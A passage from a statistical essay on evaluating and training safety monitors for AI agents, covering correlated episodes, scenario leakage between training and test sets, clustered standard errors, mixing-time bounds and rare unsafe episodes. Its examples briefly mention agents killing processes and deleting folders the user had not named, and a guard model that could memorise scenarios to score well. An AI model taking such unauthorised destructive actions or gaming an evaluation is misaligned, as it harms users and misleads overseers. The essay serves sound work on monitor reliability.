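In many collections, the episodes themselves aren't independent, because developers run the same agent several times on one scenario, meaning one task in one environment, or generate many tasks from one template. The design effect then applies one level up, with scenarios as the groups and episodes as their members. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) splits the variance of an agent's measured success rate into between-task and within-task parts. For M tasks, the between-task part is τ²/M, where τ² is the variance of the success probability from task to task. More runs of the same tasks reduce the within-task part but leave the between-task part unchanged, which matters if the result is supposed to hold for tasks other than those M.

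Members of some groups resemble each other much more than members of others do. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation (ρ) between a model's results on tasks from the same source. It was 0.74 for grade-school mathematics problems generated from one template and about 0.035 for coding tasks drawn from one software repository. The standard deviation of the score on 100 mathematics problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten.

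Suppose the running example's 1,000 episodes were ten runs each of 100 scenarios. If the monitor's errors were as correlated as the mathematics problems (ρ = 0.74), the 1,000 episodes would be equivalent to 131 independent ones. If they were as correlated as the coding tasks, the figure would be 760. In the limit m/ρ, m is now the number of scenarios, so with ρ = 0.74 even a million runs of the 100 scenarios would be equivalent to at most 135 independent episodes. Fayyazi and colleagues ran 200,000 episodes from 24 templates. For estimating an error rate on new templates, even a correlation of 0.1 within templates would make those episodes equivalent to at most 240 independent ones.

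The allocation formula also applies here. If building a scenario costs ten times as much as running and labelling one episode, the best number of runs per scenario is about 2 at ρ = 0.74 and about 17 at ρ = 0.035.

The agent episodes that Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) collected for *SAFETYDRIFT* show all these levels. They wrote 40 scenarios, ten in each of four categories, and ran each one five to ten times with an agent based on Claude Sonnet, producing 357 episodes with 2,947 steps. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It combines these into five risk levels, the highest of which is a violation, and uses past episodes to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps.

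| Category | Episodes | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |

These counts give a correlation of about 0.80 between the labels of two episodes in the same category. That figure overstates the problem for a test with a fixed mix of categories. Qiu shows this with a mathematics benchmark grouped by subject and difficulty. The grouping appeared to inflate the variance greatly when the mix of groups varied between draws, but intervals that ignored the grouping were wide enough once the mix was fixed.

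The number of independent observations then depends on how similar the runs of one scenario are within a category, which the counts do not show. The 80 violations in data handling could come from eight scenarios in which the agent always commits a violation and two in which it never does. The 100 episodes would then contain only ten independent observations. Or the agent might commit a violation in about eight of ten runs of every scenario, and the runs could then be nearly independent. Anyone planning to reuse such a collection should ask for the counts by scenario.

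### Splitting runs of one scenario between training and test

Dhodapkar and Pishori put 285 episodes in the training set and 72 in the test set. They kept the proportions of categories and violations equal in the two sets but allowed runs of the same scenario to appear in both. Each scenario has about nine runs, and four in five runs are used for training, so nearly every test episode comes from a scenario that is also in the training set. The test error therefore estimates the monitor's error on further runs of the same 40 scenarios, and may not be a good estimate of its error on new scenarios.

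The damage depends on what the monitor can learn. A guard model with billions of weights could recognise a scenario by its prompt or file names and output the label of its other runs. If all runs of a scenario shared a label, this would give it a test error of zero even if it had learned nothing about unsafe behaviour. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor reads only risk levels and the category, so it cannot memorise scenarios in this way.

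However, an episode's category is nearly enough to tell whether it is a violation. The monitor caught 94.7% of the violating test episodes and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. A rule that ignored the steps and flagged every episode in the "data handling" and "research and communication" categories would catch 180 of the 186 violating episodes (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe ones (11.7%) across all 357 episodes. The monitor's two headline rates are therefore no evidence that it gains anything from watching what the agent does.

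The small number of scenarios can also widen the margin of error. Dhodapkar and Pishori report a Wilson interval of 83% to 99% for the detection rate. This interval assumes that the 38 violating test episodes are independent, but nearly all violations occurred in 20 scenarios. If the monitor always gave the same verdict on runs of the same scenario, the 38 episodes would provide only about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 76% and 99%.

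The same caution applies to Dhodapkar and Pishori's learning curve. The monitor's accuracy in predicting the next risk level rose from 65.6% with 35 episodes to 72.3% with 178, then levelled off at around 74%. They conclude that roughly 200 episodes are enough for their five-level model. But each additional episode was another run of one of the same 40 scenarios, so the curve may have flattened because further runs added little new information, and it doesn't show how much 40 new scenarios would have improved accuracy.

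The remedy is to assign whole scenarios to either training or test. Scenarios with a common origin, such as two built from the same incident report in the running example, also belong on the same side. Qiu first split mathematics templates within each difficulty level, using a small set to estimate ρ and the rest to check the predictions. Each original question had versions at several levels, so most of the questions behind the small set also had templates in the other set. When Qiu split by original question instead, the main result did not change but a secondary result looked worse.

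Holding out a fifth of 40 scenarios leaves only eight to test on, which is very few. A developer can instead divide the scenarios into five groups, train five monitors with a different group left out each time, and test each monitor on the group left out of its training. Every scenario then contributes to the measured error, though this is the average error of five monitors trained on slightly less data than the final one.

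### Clustered standard errors

A developer can allow for correlation without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard method from the social sciences, clustered standard errors, to the evaluation of language models. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the steps of one episode. For a monitor with n test verdicts and a measured error of ē, the formula amounts to

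SE² = (1/n²) · Σ (sum of z − ē over the cluster)²,

where Σ adds up the clusters. Squaring after summing is what captures the correlation. If ē is close to zero, four wrong verdicts in four different episodes contribute about 1 each, or 4 in total. Four wrong verdicts in the same episode add up to about 4 before squaring and so contribute 16.

The adjustment can be large. Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. By the design effect formula, that ratio corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones. *evalci*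 (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, provides established statistics of this kind, so developers don't need to program the method themselves.

The clusters must be independent of each other, so if several episodes share a scenario, the developer should sum over scenarios. This also accounts for the correlation between steps.

The formula is unreliable with few clusters, because it estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with up to 100 questions, clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. Qiu tested a related method, the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random with replacement and measures how much the result varies. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never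 with one repository, because there was only one cluster to draw.

Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian method did better. It assumes that each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution whose mean is the overall rate, and infers both the mean and the spread from the data. A broad prior keeps the estimated spread from falling to zero just because a handful of clusters look alike. Qiu instead takes ρ from other data and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. With ten templates, this raised the coverage from 54% to 93%.

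### Estimating the correlation

The simplest estimate of ρ compares how much the error rate varies between episodes with how much it would vary if steps were independent. Suppose the running example's monitor is wrong on 5% of steps. With independent steps, the share of wrong verdicts in a 50-step episode would have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95/50 = 0.00095, which is a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. If the developer observes a standard deviation of 12.2 points instead, the variance is 15.7 times as large. This ratio is the design effect, so

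ρ ≈ (15.7 − 1) / (50 − 1) = 0.3.

Episodes of unequal length need a weighted version of the design effect. Rutterford and colleagues point out that using the average length would understate the variance, because long episodes contribute disproportionately to it.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) estimated ρ, the correlation between an agent's repeated attempts at the same question, at 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools. These figures are for the agent's success, not a monitor's accuracy, but they suggest that repeated runs of one scenario are far from independent. With 64 attempts per question, the design effect is between 20 and 50. One formula in the paper divides by the total number of attempts as though they were independent, which would make the standard error for new questions 4 to 7 times too small.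 The paper later gives sound advice to spread a fixed number of runs over as many different tasks as possible. When the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

Estimating ρ requires many clusters, as clustered standard errors do. When Qiu used pilot data from six original questions to predict how much concentrating a test on ten templates would inflate the standard deviation, most predictions were between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15 questions, most were between 11% too low and 16% too high. Earlier results on the same test can replace a pilot. For the coding benchmark, the published results of three other systems predicted the inflation for a new system to within about 1% at the median. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across individual systems. A developer can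 therefore plan a test using ρ from earlier monitors but should estimate it again from the new monitor's mistakes.

If no good estimate of ρ exists, planning for a high value is the cautious choice, though Rutterford and colleagues warn that this can make a study larger than necessary. In the running example, assuming ρ = 0.5 instead of 0.3 would lower the effective sample size from 3,200 steps to 2,000, so the developer would need about 60% more episodes for the same precision.

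## Learning from correlated steps

Training a monitor of single steps means choosing one monitor from many, and the effective sample size for estimating an average doesn't determine how good the chosen one will be. Suppose the developer in the running example, who has 50,000 labelled steps from 1,000 independent episodes, wants a low step error on new episodes. For episode verdicts, the bounds of order d log T are already stated in numbers of episodes and hold under any dependence between steps.

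The 50,000 steps in 1,000 episodes of 50 steps each are worth at least 1,000 independent examples. If the developer picks one step at random from each episode, the chosen steps are i.i.d., and every bound for independent examples holds with n = 1,000. A monitor's step error is its error rate on steps chosen this way. If some linear monitor is perfect and all constants are one, the step error is about 104/1,000, or 0.10. If all 50,000 steps counted as independent examples, it would be about 0.002. Counting them as more than 1,000 independent examples requires an assumption about how the steps of an episode depend on each other.

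### A process that forgets its past

The usual assumption is that the dependence between steps weakens as they get further apart. For example, an agent might be in either a normal or a risky state at each step, moving from normal to risky with probability 0.02 and from risky to normal with probability 0.08. In the long run it spends 20% of its steps in the risky state, and each episode starts there with probability 0.2.

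An equivalent description is easier to work with. At each step, with probability 0.1, the agent draws a new state, which is risky with probability 0.2. Otherwise it keeps its current state. The chance of entering the risky state is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the chance of leaving it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, as before. Two steps that are k apart share a state if no draw happens between them, which has probability 0.9^k, and are independent otherwise. Their correlation is therefore 0.9^k, which is 0.35 at ten steps apart and below 0.01 at 49.

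Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence*, give the variance of an average for such a sequence. If s² is the variance at one step and ρ_k the correlation at distance k, the average over T steps has variance

(s²/T) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/T) ρ_k], summed over k = 1, …, T − 1.

For 50 steps with ρ_k = 0.9^k, the bracket is 15.4, so the episode is equivalent to 50/15.4 = 3.2 independent steps for estimating the share of risky steps. A constant correlation of 0.3 gave almost the same figure earlier, but the difference grows with episode length. With 500 steps, an episode with the decaying correlation is equivalent to 27 independent steps, while one with a constant correlation of 0.3 cannot exceed 3.3 at any length.

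Two quantities describe how quickly the influence of a process's past fades. The beta-mixing coefficient β(k) is the most that knowing the episode so far can change the probability of an event k or more steps ahead, averaged over possible histories. In the example, learning that the agent is in the risky state raises the chance that it will be there k steps later by 0.8 × 0.9^k, and learning that it is in the normal state lowers that chance by 0.2 × 0.9^k. Weighting these changes by the probabilities of the two states, 0.2 and 0.8, gives β(k) = 0.32 × 0.9^k. A process is beta-mixing if β(k) tends to zero as k grows.

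The mixing time κ is the smallest number of steps after which, from any starting state, no event's probability differs by more than 1/4 from its long-run value. This is the standard definition for a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and Karagulyan and Alquier (2026) use it in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*. Here the difference is largest when the chain starts in the risky state. From that state, it is 0.8 × 0.9^k after k steps, which first falls below 1/4 at k = 12, so κ = 12.

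### Blocking

In 1994 Bin Yu published the argument that most bounds for mixing processes still rely on. It applies to one long sequence of n = 2μa steps from a stationary process, meaning one whose statistics don't change over time:

- Cut the sequence into 2μ blocks of a steps each.
- Drop every second block, so that a gap of a steps separates each remaining block from the next.
- Replace the μ remaining blocks with independent blocks that have the same distribution. This changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a).
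- Apply the theory for independent data to the μ blocks, and add the price of the replacement to the failure probability δ.

Only the proof drops blocks, so training can still use every step. But the sample size in the resulting bound is μ, not n.

Shorter blocks give a larger μ but also a larger penalty, which is 4(μ − 1)β(a) in the training bound that Habib and Shihab use. Suppose the developer had one unbroken sequence of 50,000 steps from the two-state process and let the penalty take up half of δ = 0.05. The shortest permissible block would then be 91 steps, which gives μ = 274. The same sequence is equivalent to about 2,600 independent steps under the variance formula.

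A block of one mixing time (12 steps) would be much too short. Habib and Shihab point out that a mixing time defined by a fixed tolerance leaves a constant error at every boundary between blocks, and these errors add up to more than any useful δ. Blocks must be long enough to keep this sum small, which is why the bound includes the logarithm of the amount of data.

Blocking does not help in the running example. If the developer keeps only the first and last step of each episode, the two are 49 steps apart. Since β(49) = 0.0018, treating them as independent adds 0.0018 per episode to the bound on the failure probability. Over 1,000 episodes that adds 1.8, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. With episodes of 500 steps, the developer could keep five widely spaced steps from each and count them as 5,000 examples.

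Correlated data can be worth more than blocking can prove. In the description with random draws, an episode of 50 steps contains 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 independent draws on average. Suppose each draw gives the agent a whole situation, with its 100 features and its label, instead of one of two states, and the agent keeps that situation until the next draw. Then 1,000 training episodes contain about 5,900 independent situations, nearly six times as many as blocking can establish. Some of these situations appear many times, and the bounds for a perfect fit apply to the distinct ones.

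### A risky state that the agent cannot leave

Now suppose the risky state is permanent, so an agent that enters it never leaves. The agent is in the normal state before the first step of every episode, and at each step it still has a 0.02 probability of moving from the normal state to the risky one. About 64% of 50-step episodes end in the risky state.

If the agent never leaves the risky state after entering it, longer episodes add little. An episode of 500 steps contains at most one entry into the risky state, compared with about eight in the original process. For estimating the share of risky steps, a 50-step episode provides only as much information as 1.5 independent steps. A single long run is nearly useless, because the agent enters the risky state after 50 steps on average and every later step is risky.

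The process can meet the formal conditions for mixing despite this failure. Every run ends up in the risky state wherever it starts, and the mixing time is 69 steps. But bounds for mixing processes usually assume that the process starts in its long-run distribution, which here puts the agent in the risky state at every step. A guarantee under that assumption covers only what happens after the agent has gone wrong.

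If the agent's state is instead set before the first step and never changes, β(k) stays at 0.32 for every k and the mixing time is infinite. Each episode then gives one observation of the state, however long it runs.

*Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) covers some processes that never return to earlier states. Its results require the function that generates each state from the last to be contractive, which roughly means that two runs from different starting points draw closer if they receive the same random inputs. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file violates this condition, because no later inputs bring its run closer to one in which the file still exists.

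### Whether agent episodes mix

Real agent episodes probably do not mix. The agent's context grows with every step, so a sentence in the user's first message can still determine what the agent does at step 50. Files, credentials and sent messages also persist. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, by Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, gives human dialogue as an example of a process that does not mix, and an agent's exchange with its user and tools resembles a dialogue.

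How much a classifier learns from each extra step also depends on its features. A feature that describes only the current command, such as its length, may become nearly uncorrelated with its earlier values within a few steps, but a feature that describes the whole episode so far stays correlated for longer. For example, one input to Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor is the sensitivity of the data read so far, which can rise during an episode but never fall. A monitor often needs such features, as in the leak through a shared workspace, so the features that make it accurate may also reduce how much it learns from each extra step.

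A developer can test for mixing by training a second classifier to tell two types of pair apart. Half the pairs are steps that are k apart in the same episode. In the other half, the second step is swapped for the step at the same position in another episode. If the classifier is right on a share A of new pairs, β(k) is at least 2A − 1, so an accuracy of 75% at a distance of 40 steps would show that β(40) is at least 0.5. A language model reading the raw text would probably recognise shared file names and score close to 100%. The result is harder to predict for a classifier that uses only 100 coarse features. The test can refute mixing but can't confirm it, because a poor score may only mean that the classifier was weak.

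### Three effective sample sizes

The literature gives three estimates of the effective sample size of m episodes of T steps. The rough step error in this table is 104 divided by the effective sample size, assuming that some linear monitor is perfect.

| Effective sample size | Running example | Rough step error | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1,000 | 0.10 | Independent episodes |
| mT/κ | 4,200 with κ = 12 | 0.025 | Fast mixing, and episodes much longer than κ |
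| mT | 50,000 | 0.002 | A correct statistical model, fresh noise at each step and varied inputs |

By the earlier rough estimates, the amount of data in the middle row would be enough for an error of 0.05 if some linear monitor is perfect or if the best one errs on 2% of cases, but not if we know nothing about the best monitor.

Theorists obtain mT/κ by joining the episodes into one long sequence. Shekhtman and colleagues observe that this sequence always mixes within T steps, because a new, independent episode has started by then. Without further assumptions, κ is therefore T and the result is mT/T = m, the same as counting episodes. A larger number requires β(k) to fall exponentially within each episode.

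The κ in their formal statement is also larger than the textbook mixing time. It is the number of steps after which the bound on β(k) falls below δ/(mT), and the episode must be at least 2κ steps long. For the two-state process and the developer's data, this κ is 121, so the bound would apply only to episodes of at least 242 steps. The 4,200 in the table is a rule of thumb. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* describes multiplication by the mixing time as the usual drawback of such methods and proposes a bound that avoids it.

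### How regression can use every step

The most favourable row comes from regression, where the label is a number. Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi study linear regression in *Learning from many trajectories*. Each step has F features (the paper writes n), and its label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The learner chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training steps. Once the number of episodes exceeds a constant times F, the worst-case expected squared error in predicting the noise-free label on new episodes is of order F/(mT), the same rate as for mT independent examples.

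The result holds without mixing, provided that the noise at each step averages zero given everything that came before, and that the features vary enough. Theensuing requirement on the features, called the trajectory small-ball condition, is that any weighted combination of them must be unlikely to stay near zero throughout each window of steps, whatever happened earlier.

Labelling every step can reduce a classifier's error even when an episode repeats one input. Suppose the features of the first step come from a normal distribution and every later step copies them, but each label has independent noise with variance σ². Averaging fifty labels for the same input gives one label with a fiftieth of the noise variance. With m episodes of T steps each, the developer therefore has the equivalent of m examples with noise variance σ²/T. The usual error for regression on m examples with F features,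 σ²F/m, becomes σ²F/(mT).

The same case shows why there must be more episodes than features. Fifty episodes of copied steps supply only 50 distinct inputs, which can't determine 100 weights however many times the labels are repeated. If the features follow a linear dynamical system (each step's features are a fixed linear function of the previous step's, plus noise), some learning is possible with fewer episodes than features, but the worst-case error is then on the order of F²/(m²T). This is F/m times the F/(mT) rate that applies when there are more episodes than features.

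Error increases when test episodes are longer than the training episodes. For linear systems that don't grow exponentially, *Learning from many trajectories* finds that the error is multiplied by T′/T, where T′ is the length of the test episodes and T is the length of the training episodes. Training on 50 steps and predicting over 500 would make the error ten times as large. For systems that do grow exponentially, the error can increase exponentially with the extra length.

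Shekhtman and colleagues extend the mT rate to maximum likelihood, which fits a probability model of whole episodes by choosing the parameters that make the observed episodes most probable. Their method, Hellinger localization, has two stages. They first treat each episode as one example and show that the fitted distribution over episodes is close to the true one. The squared Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between the two distributions, falls in proportion to 1/m.

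The second stage converts this into closeness of the parameters. If θ is the vector of fitted parameters and θ* the true one, then for nearby values the squared Hellinger distance is approximately

¼ (θ − θ*)ᵀ I (θ − θ*),

where I is the Fisher information matrix of an episode, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameter values. The Fisher information of an episode is a sum over its steps. If every step contributes, it grows in proportion to T, so a distance of order 1/m implies a squared parameter error of order 1/(mT).

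Suppose, for example, that the developer wants to estimate the probability of entering the risky state in the two-state process. Every step from the normal state is an independent trial with probability 0.02, so 1,000 episodes provide about 39,200 trials and a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. For estimating the share of risky steps, the same episodes provide the equivalent of only 3,200 independent steps.

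With a permanent risky state, trials stop once the agent enters it. An episode of 50 steps supplies about 32 trials and an episode of 500 steps supplies 50, so ten times as many steps provide only a little over 50% more information. The information per step falls towards zero as episodes get longer, which violates the condition that every direction in parameter space keeps receiving information. The theory also requires that the class of models contain the true distribution and that the derivatives of the log-likelihood not grow too fast. For squared-loss regression with non-linear models, Shekhtman and colleagues describe earlier results that also reach the mT rate, but the number of examples needed before that rate applies can grow exponentially with the dimension.

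### Whether a monitor can use every step

Neither paper proves its rate for classifiers like the developer's monitor. *Learning from many trajectories* leaves classification to future work, and none of the four case studies by Shekhtman and colleagues covers a classifier trained on labelled steps.

A counterexample rules out a general mT bound for monitors. If every step of an episode is a copy of the first, including its label, the 50,000 labelled steps contain only the information in 1,000 labelled examples. The earlier lower bound for 1,000 independent examples, an error of 0.3% on a worst-case distribution, therefore still applies. Longer episodes do not lower that bound, whereas under an mT rate the error would approach zero as episodes grew longer.

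Each copy must include the original label, because a learner could average out fresh label noise across copies. Noise is only part of the difference between regression and classification. Without noise, a developer can find 100 weights exactly from 1,000 distinct inputs with numerical labels by solving a system of linear equations. If the labels are instead "safe" or "unsafe", they show only which side of the boundary each input lies on, and many boundaries fit. A classifier therefore needs new inputs, which copies don't provide, even when its labels are perfect.

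Some monitors could come close to mT. Suppose the probability of an unsafe label depends on the features through a fixed formula with unknown weights, as in logistic regression, and each label is drawn independently given the features. If the features also vary enough, maximum likelihood should be able to use all the steps. The independence assumption is doubtful. In the virtual-machine episode, killing the processes and removing the folders were both unsafe because the user had not named those machines. If no feature records what the user authorised, the model will underestimate the probability that each action is unsafe, and its errors will be correlated within the episode.

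The damage then depends on the feature. Consider a least-squares fit with one feature x, centred on zero, and let e be the part of the label that the model can't explain. The error in the fitted weight is proportional to the sum of x·e over all steps. If x and e are independent of each other, and have intraclass correlations of ρ_x and ρ_e, the products from two steps of the same episode have a correlation of ρ_x·ρ_e. By the calculation behind the design effect, the variance of the weight grows by a factor of

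1 + (T − 1) ρ_x ρ_e.

With ρ_e = 0.3 in the running example, different features give very different results:

| Feature | ρ_x | Effective number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant within each episode, such as the type of task | 1 | 3,200 |
| Mildly persistent | 0.1 | 20,200 |
| Unrelated from one step to the next | 0 | 50,000 |

The effective sample size of the 50,000 steps therefore depends on the feature being learned. A monitor may learn a lot from them about which commands are dangerous, but very little about which tasks or users are. The formula is for squared error and one feature, but the same difference between features should hold for a linear classifier.

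### Lower bounds with a mixing-time factor

The counterexample with copies also works for processes that mix. In this version, the agent keeps its current situation, label included, with probability 1 − 1/κ at each step and otherwise draws a new one, so κ is the average number of steps between draws and is proportional to the mixing time. A sequence of n steps contains about n/κ distinct examples, and a learner can't do better than it would with that many independent ones, so the factor of κ is unavoidable in the worst case for classifiers in general. Habib and Shihab use the same construction, which they call sticky refresh, to show that guarantees for one fixed monitor must also widen in proportion to √κ.

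Guy Bresler and co-authors published lower bounds in 2020 for linear regression on a single sequence. According to *Learning from many trajectories*, they showed that no useful guarantee is possible until the sequence is longer than a constant times κF. Beyond that length, the error matches the rate for independent data if the labels follow a linear model with fresh noise. For less favourable noise, the whole error rate is multiplied by κ. With κ = 12 and 100 features, a single run would have to exceed about 1,200 steps, ignoring constants, before any useful guarantee was possible.

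*Minimax Optimality and Spectral Routing for Majority-Vote Ensembles under Markov Dependence* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives a similar bound for classification. For some constant c, no training method can keep the expected excess error below c√(κ/n) on every stationary, reversible Markov chain in a fixed number of dimensions. A chain is reversible if it looks the same run backwards. This bound is the agnostic rate with n replaced by n/κ.

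The proof sketch has a gap. In the construction, a hidden vector determines both the average of the features and the rule for the labels. The sketch calculates how much n steps reveal about this vector through the features, which reveal little because they change slowly, but it omits what each label reveals. The bound may still be correct, and the argument from copied situations makes a factor of this kind plausible, but the sketch alone doesn't prove it.

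Shihab and colleagues also claim that uniform bagging, which trains several monitors on random samples of steps and combines their votes, does worse than the best method by a factor of √κ. This claim depends on the same construction. A simpler reason to be wary of uniform bagging is that monitors trained on different steps of the same episodes learn from similar situations, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Sampling whole episodes avoids this.

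### A claim that dependence costs nothing

*Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (Lauer, 2023) conflicts with all of these lower bounds. It states that the standard VC bounds hold in exactly the same form for dependent data, with n equal to the total number of steps. These bounds apply to the expected error at each step, averaged over the steps and over all possible runs. If the steps are identically distributed, this average is the step error on new data. The basic theorem requires no mixing condition or other assumption about dependence, and the version with a faster rate assumes only that the process is stationary.

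The earlier formula of 68,000 examples for the linear monitor does not apply to a single episode of 68,000 steps, as the case of identical copies shows. If a fixed monitor errs on half of all situations and every step repeats the first, label included, the training error is 0 or 1, each with probability one half. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the basic theorem would guarantee, with probability at least 95%, that the true error exceeds the training error by no more than 0.024. But the gap is 0.5 whenever the training error is 0, which happens half of the time. The sequence of copies is stationary, so it is also a counterexample to the faster version.

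The mistake is in a step called symmetrisation. The proof takes the difference between the error at each training step and the error on an independent imaginary example from the same distribution. Each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. If the differences were also independent, multiplying each by its own random sign would leave the distribution of their average unchanged. The proof uses this result without establishing independence. When the training steps are copies of one another, they all have the same error, so the average difference stays close to +½ or −½. Random signs would make the differences largely cancel, bringing the average close to zero.

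Lauer also derives bounds from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of monitors can fit random labels. These bounds depend on a concentration inequality that fails in the same case, because the average of n copies of a single coin flip is ½ away from its expected value, whatever n is.

A fixed monitor has some probability of error at each step, given everything that happened before it. The observed error rate on a recorded run will be close to the average of these probabilities, and the gap shrinks at the usual rate in n however the steps depend on each other. If every step is a copy of the first, each probability is 0 or 1 from the second step on, so the match is nearly perfect. But this average describes only the recorded run, and doesn't tell the developer how often the monitor will err on new runs.

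A weaker result holds for whole classes of monitors. The online bibliography *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* lists a paper showing that classes of finite VC dimension satisfy uniform laws of averages under strong dependence. Under such a law, the training error of every monitor in the class eventually approaches its true error, but the law doesn't specify how many steps that takes.

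### Estimating the dependence from data

A bound that depends on the mixing time is of little use to a developer who doesn't know the mixing time. Karagulyan and Alquier note that too optimistic a guess makes the bound wrong and too cautious a guess makes it needlessly weak, so they estimate the dependence from the same data instead.

Their PAC-Bayes bound covers a monitor drawn at random from a probability distribution over monitors. The penalty for searching among monitors depends on how far that distribution has moved from one fixed before training. The bound accounts for dependence between steps through the pseudo-spectral gap, which is near 0 for processes whose earlier states influence later ones for a long time, and is 0.19 for the two-state process. Consider­ing 20 prompts weighted equally in advance and 50,000 consecutive steps of a chain with that gap, the bound limits the excess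 of the true error over the training error to about 8 percentage points if the developer sets its free parameter well. For 50,000 independent steps, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would give a limit of 0.8 points.

When the chain has finitely many states, the developer can estimate the gap from data, but the estimate is reliable only if the data contain many visits to every state. For the two-state process, the exponent in the formula for the estimate's failure probability is about 11 when the estimate has to be within 50% of the true value. If the risky state took up 1% of steps instead of 20%, the exponent would fall to about 0.02 and the formula would guarantee nothing. For chains with infinitely many states, estimation requires strong assumptions about the process. An agent whose state includes its whole context has no practical limit on its number of states.

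Habib and Shihab give one bound for trained monitors and another for fixed ones. The bound for trained monitors covers weighted votes among a finite set of simple rules, and its penalty shrinks as the margin of the vote grows. This bound uses blocking and requires a known upper limit on β(k). With 100 rules and 50,000 consecutive steps of the two-state process, its two penalty terms total more than 1 whatever the margin, so the bound gives no information. For a monitor fixed in advance, the same sequence gives an error bar of 2.7 percentage points.

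A developer can also use their bound for fixed monitors without knowing how quickly the dependence between steps fades. The developer cuts the sequence into long batches, calculates the monitor's error rate on each, and treats these rates as independent observations in an ordinary t-interval. A batch length of n^(2/3) is a safe choice if the dependence fades within far fewer steps than that. For 50,000 steps, this gives 36 batches of about 1,360 steps. On recordings from motion sensors, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended, while intervals that ignored the dependence did so 38% of the time.

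A developer with separate episodes can treat each episode as a batch, which amounts to using clustered standard errors and needs no assumption about mixing. This method applies only to testing a finished monitor.

For training, the developer can test how much additional steps help by comparing two monitors. One is trained on all 50 steps of 200 episodes, and the other on ten randomly chosen steps from each of 1,000 episodes, with the features still calculated from the full prefix. Both training sets contain 10,000 labelled steps with the same distribution. If the steps were independent, the two monitors would do equally well on average on held-out episodes. If the first does much worse, labelling more episodes improves the monitor more than labelling more steps per episode. Repeating the comparison with several random selections shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

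## Rare unsafe episodes

So far, every wrong verdict has counted equally towards the error, which works badly when the agent rarely misbehaves. Suppose that in the running example the base rate p, the share of episodes that are unsafe, is 0.001. A monitor that never flags anything would miss every unsafe episode but be wrong on only 0.1% of all episodes, one-fiftieth of the error the developer will tolerate.

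A training method that minimises the overall error tends to produce such a monitor. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2023) explains that the rare class contributes so little to the overall error that minimising that error is nearly the same as minimising false alarms. The developer's 1,000 episodes also provide very little to learn from, because they contain only one unsafe episode on average and have a 37% chance of containing none.

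### Separate limits on misses and false alarms

The developer can instead set separate limits on the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Only unsafe episodes provide evidence about the false-negative rate, and only safe ones about the false-positive rate.

The earlier calculation for a single fixed monitor applies to each class separately. If a monitor misses more than 10% of unsafe episodes, its chance of catching 29 independent ones in a row is below 0.9^29, or about 0.047. Supporting a miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence therefore requires at least 29 unsafe episodes if the monitor catches them all, 46 if it misses one, and 61 if it misses two.

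At p = 0.001, finding thirty unsafe episodes requires labelling about 30,000 randomly drawn episodes on average. The number of unsafe episodes varies by chance, so a developer needs to draw and label about 39,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least thirty.

Safe episodes are plentiful, but the limit on false alarms has to be much stricter. Out of 100,000 episodes at this base rate, 100 are unsafe, and a monitor with a miss rate of 10% catches 90 of them. The share of its flags that are correct then depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

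| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 episodes | Share of flags that are correct | Safe episodes needed, with no false alarm, to support this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% | 59 |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 29,956 |

If a monitor misses 10% of unsafe episodes and falsely flags 1% of safe ones, 99% of its flags would be correct on a benchmark where half of the episodes are unsafe. In use, if only one episode in 1,000 is unsafe (p = 0.001), eleven out of twelve flags would be wrong. To confirm that the false-alarm rate is low enough for nine flags in ten to be correct, a developer needs about 30,000 safe episodes without a false alarm. Finding thirty unsafe episodes takes about the same number of random episodes. For just over half of the flags to be correct, about 3,300 safe episodes without a false alarm are enough.

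### Neyman-Pearson classification

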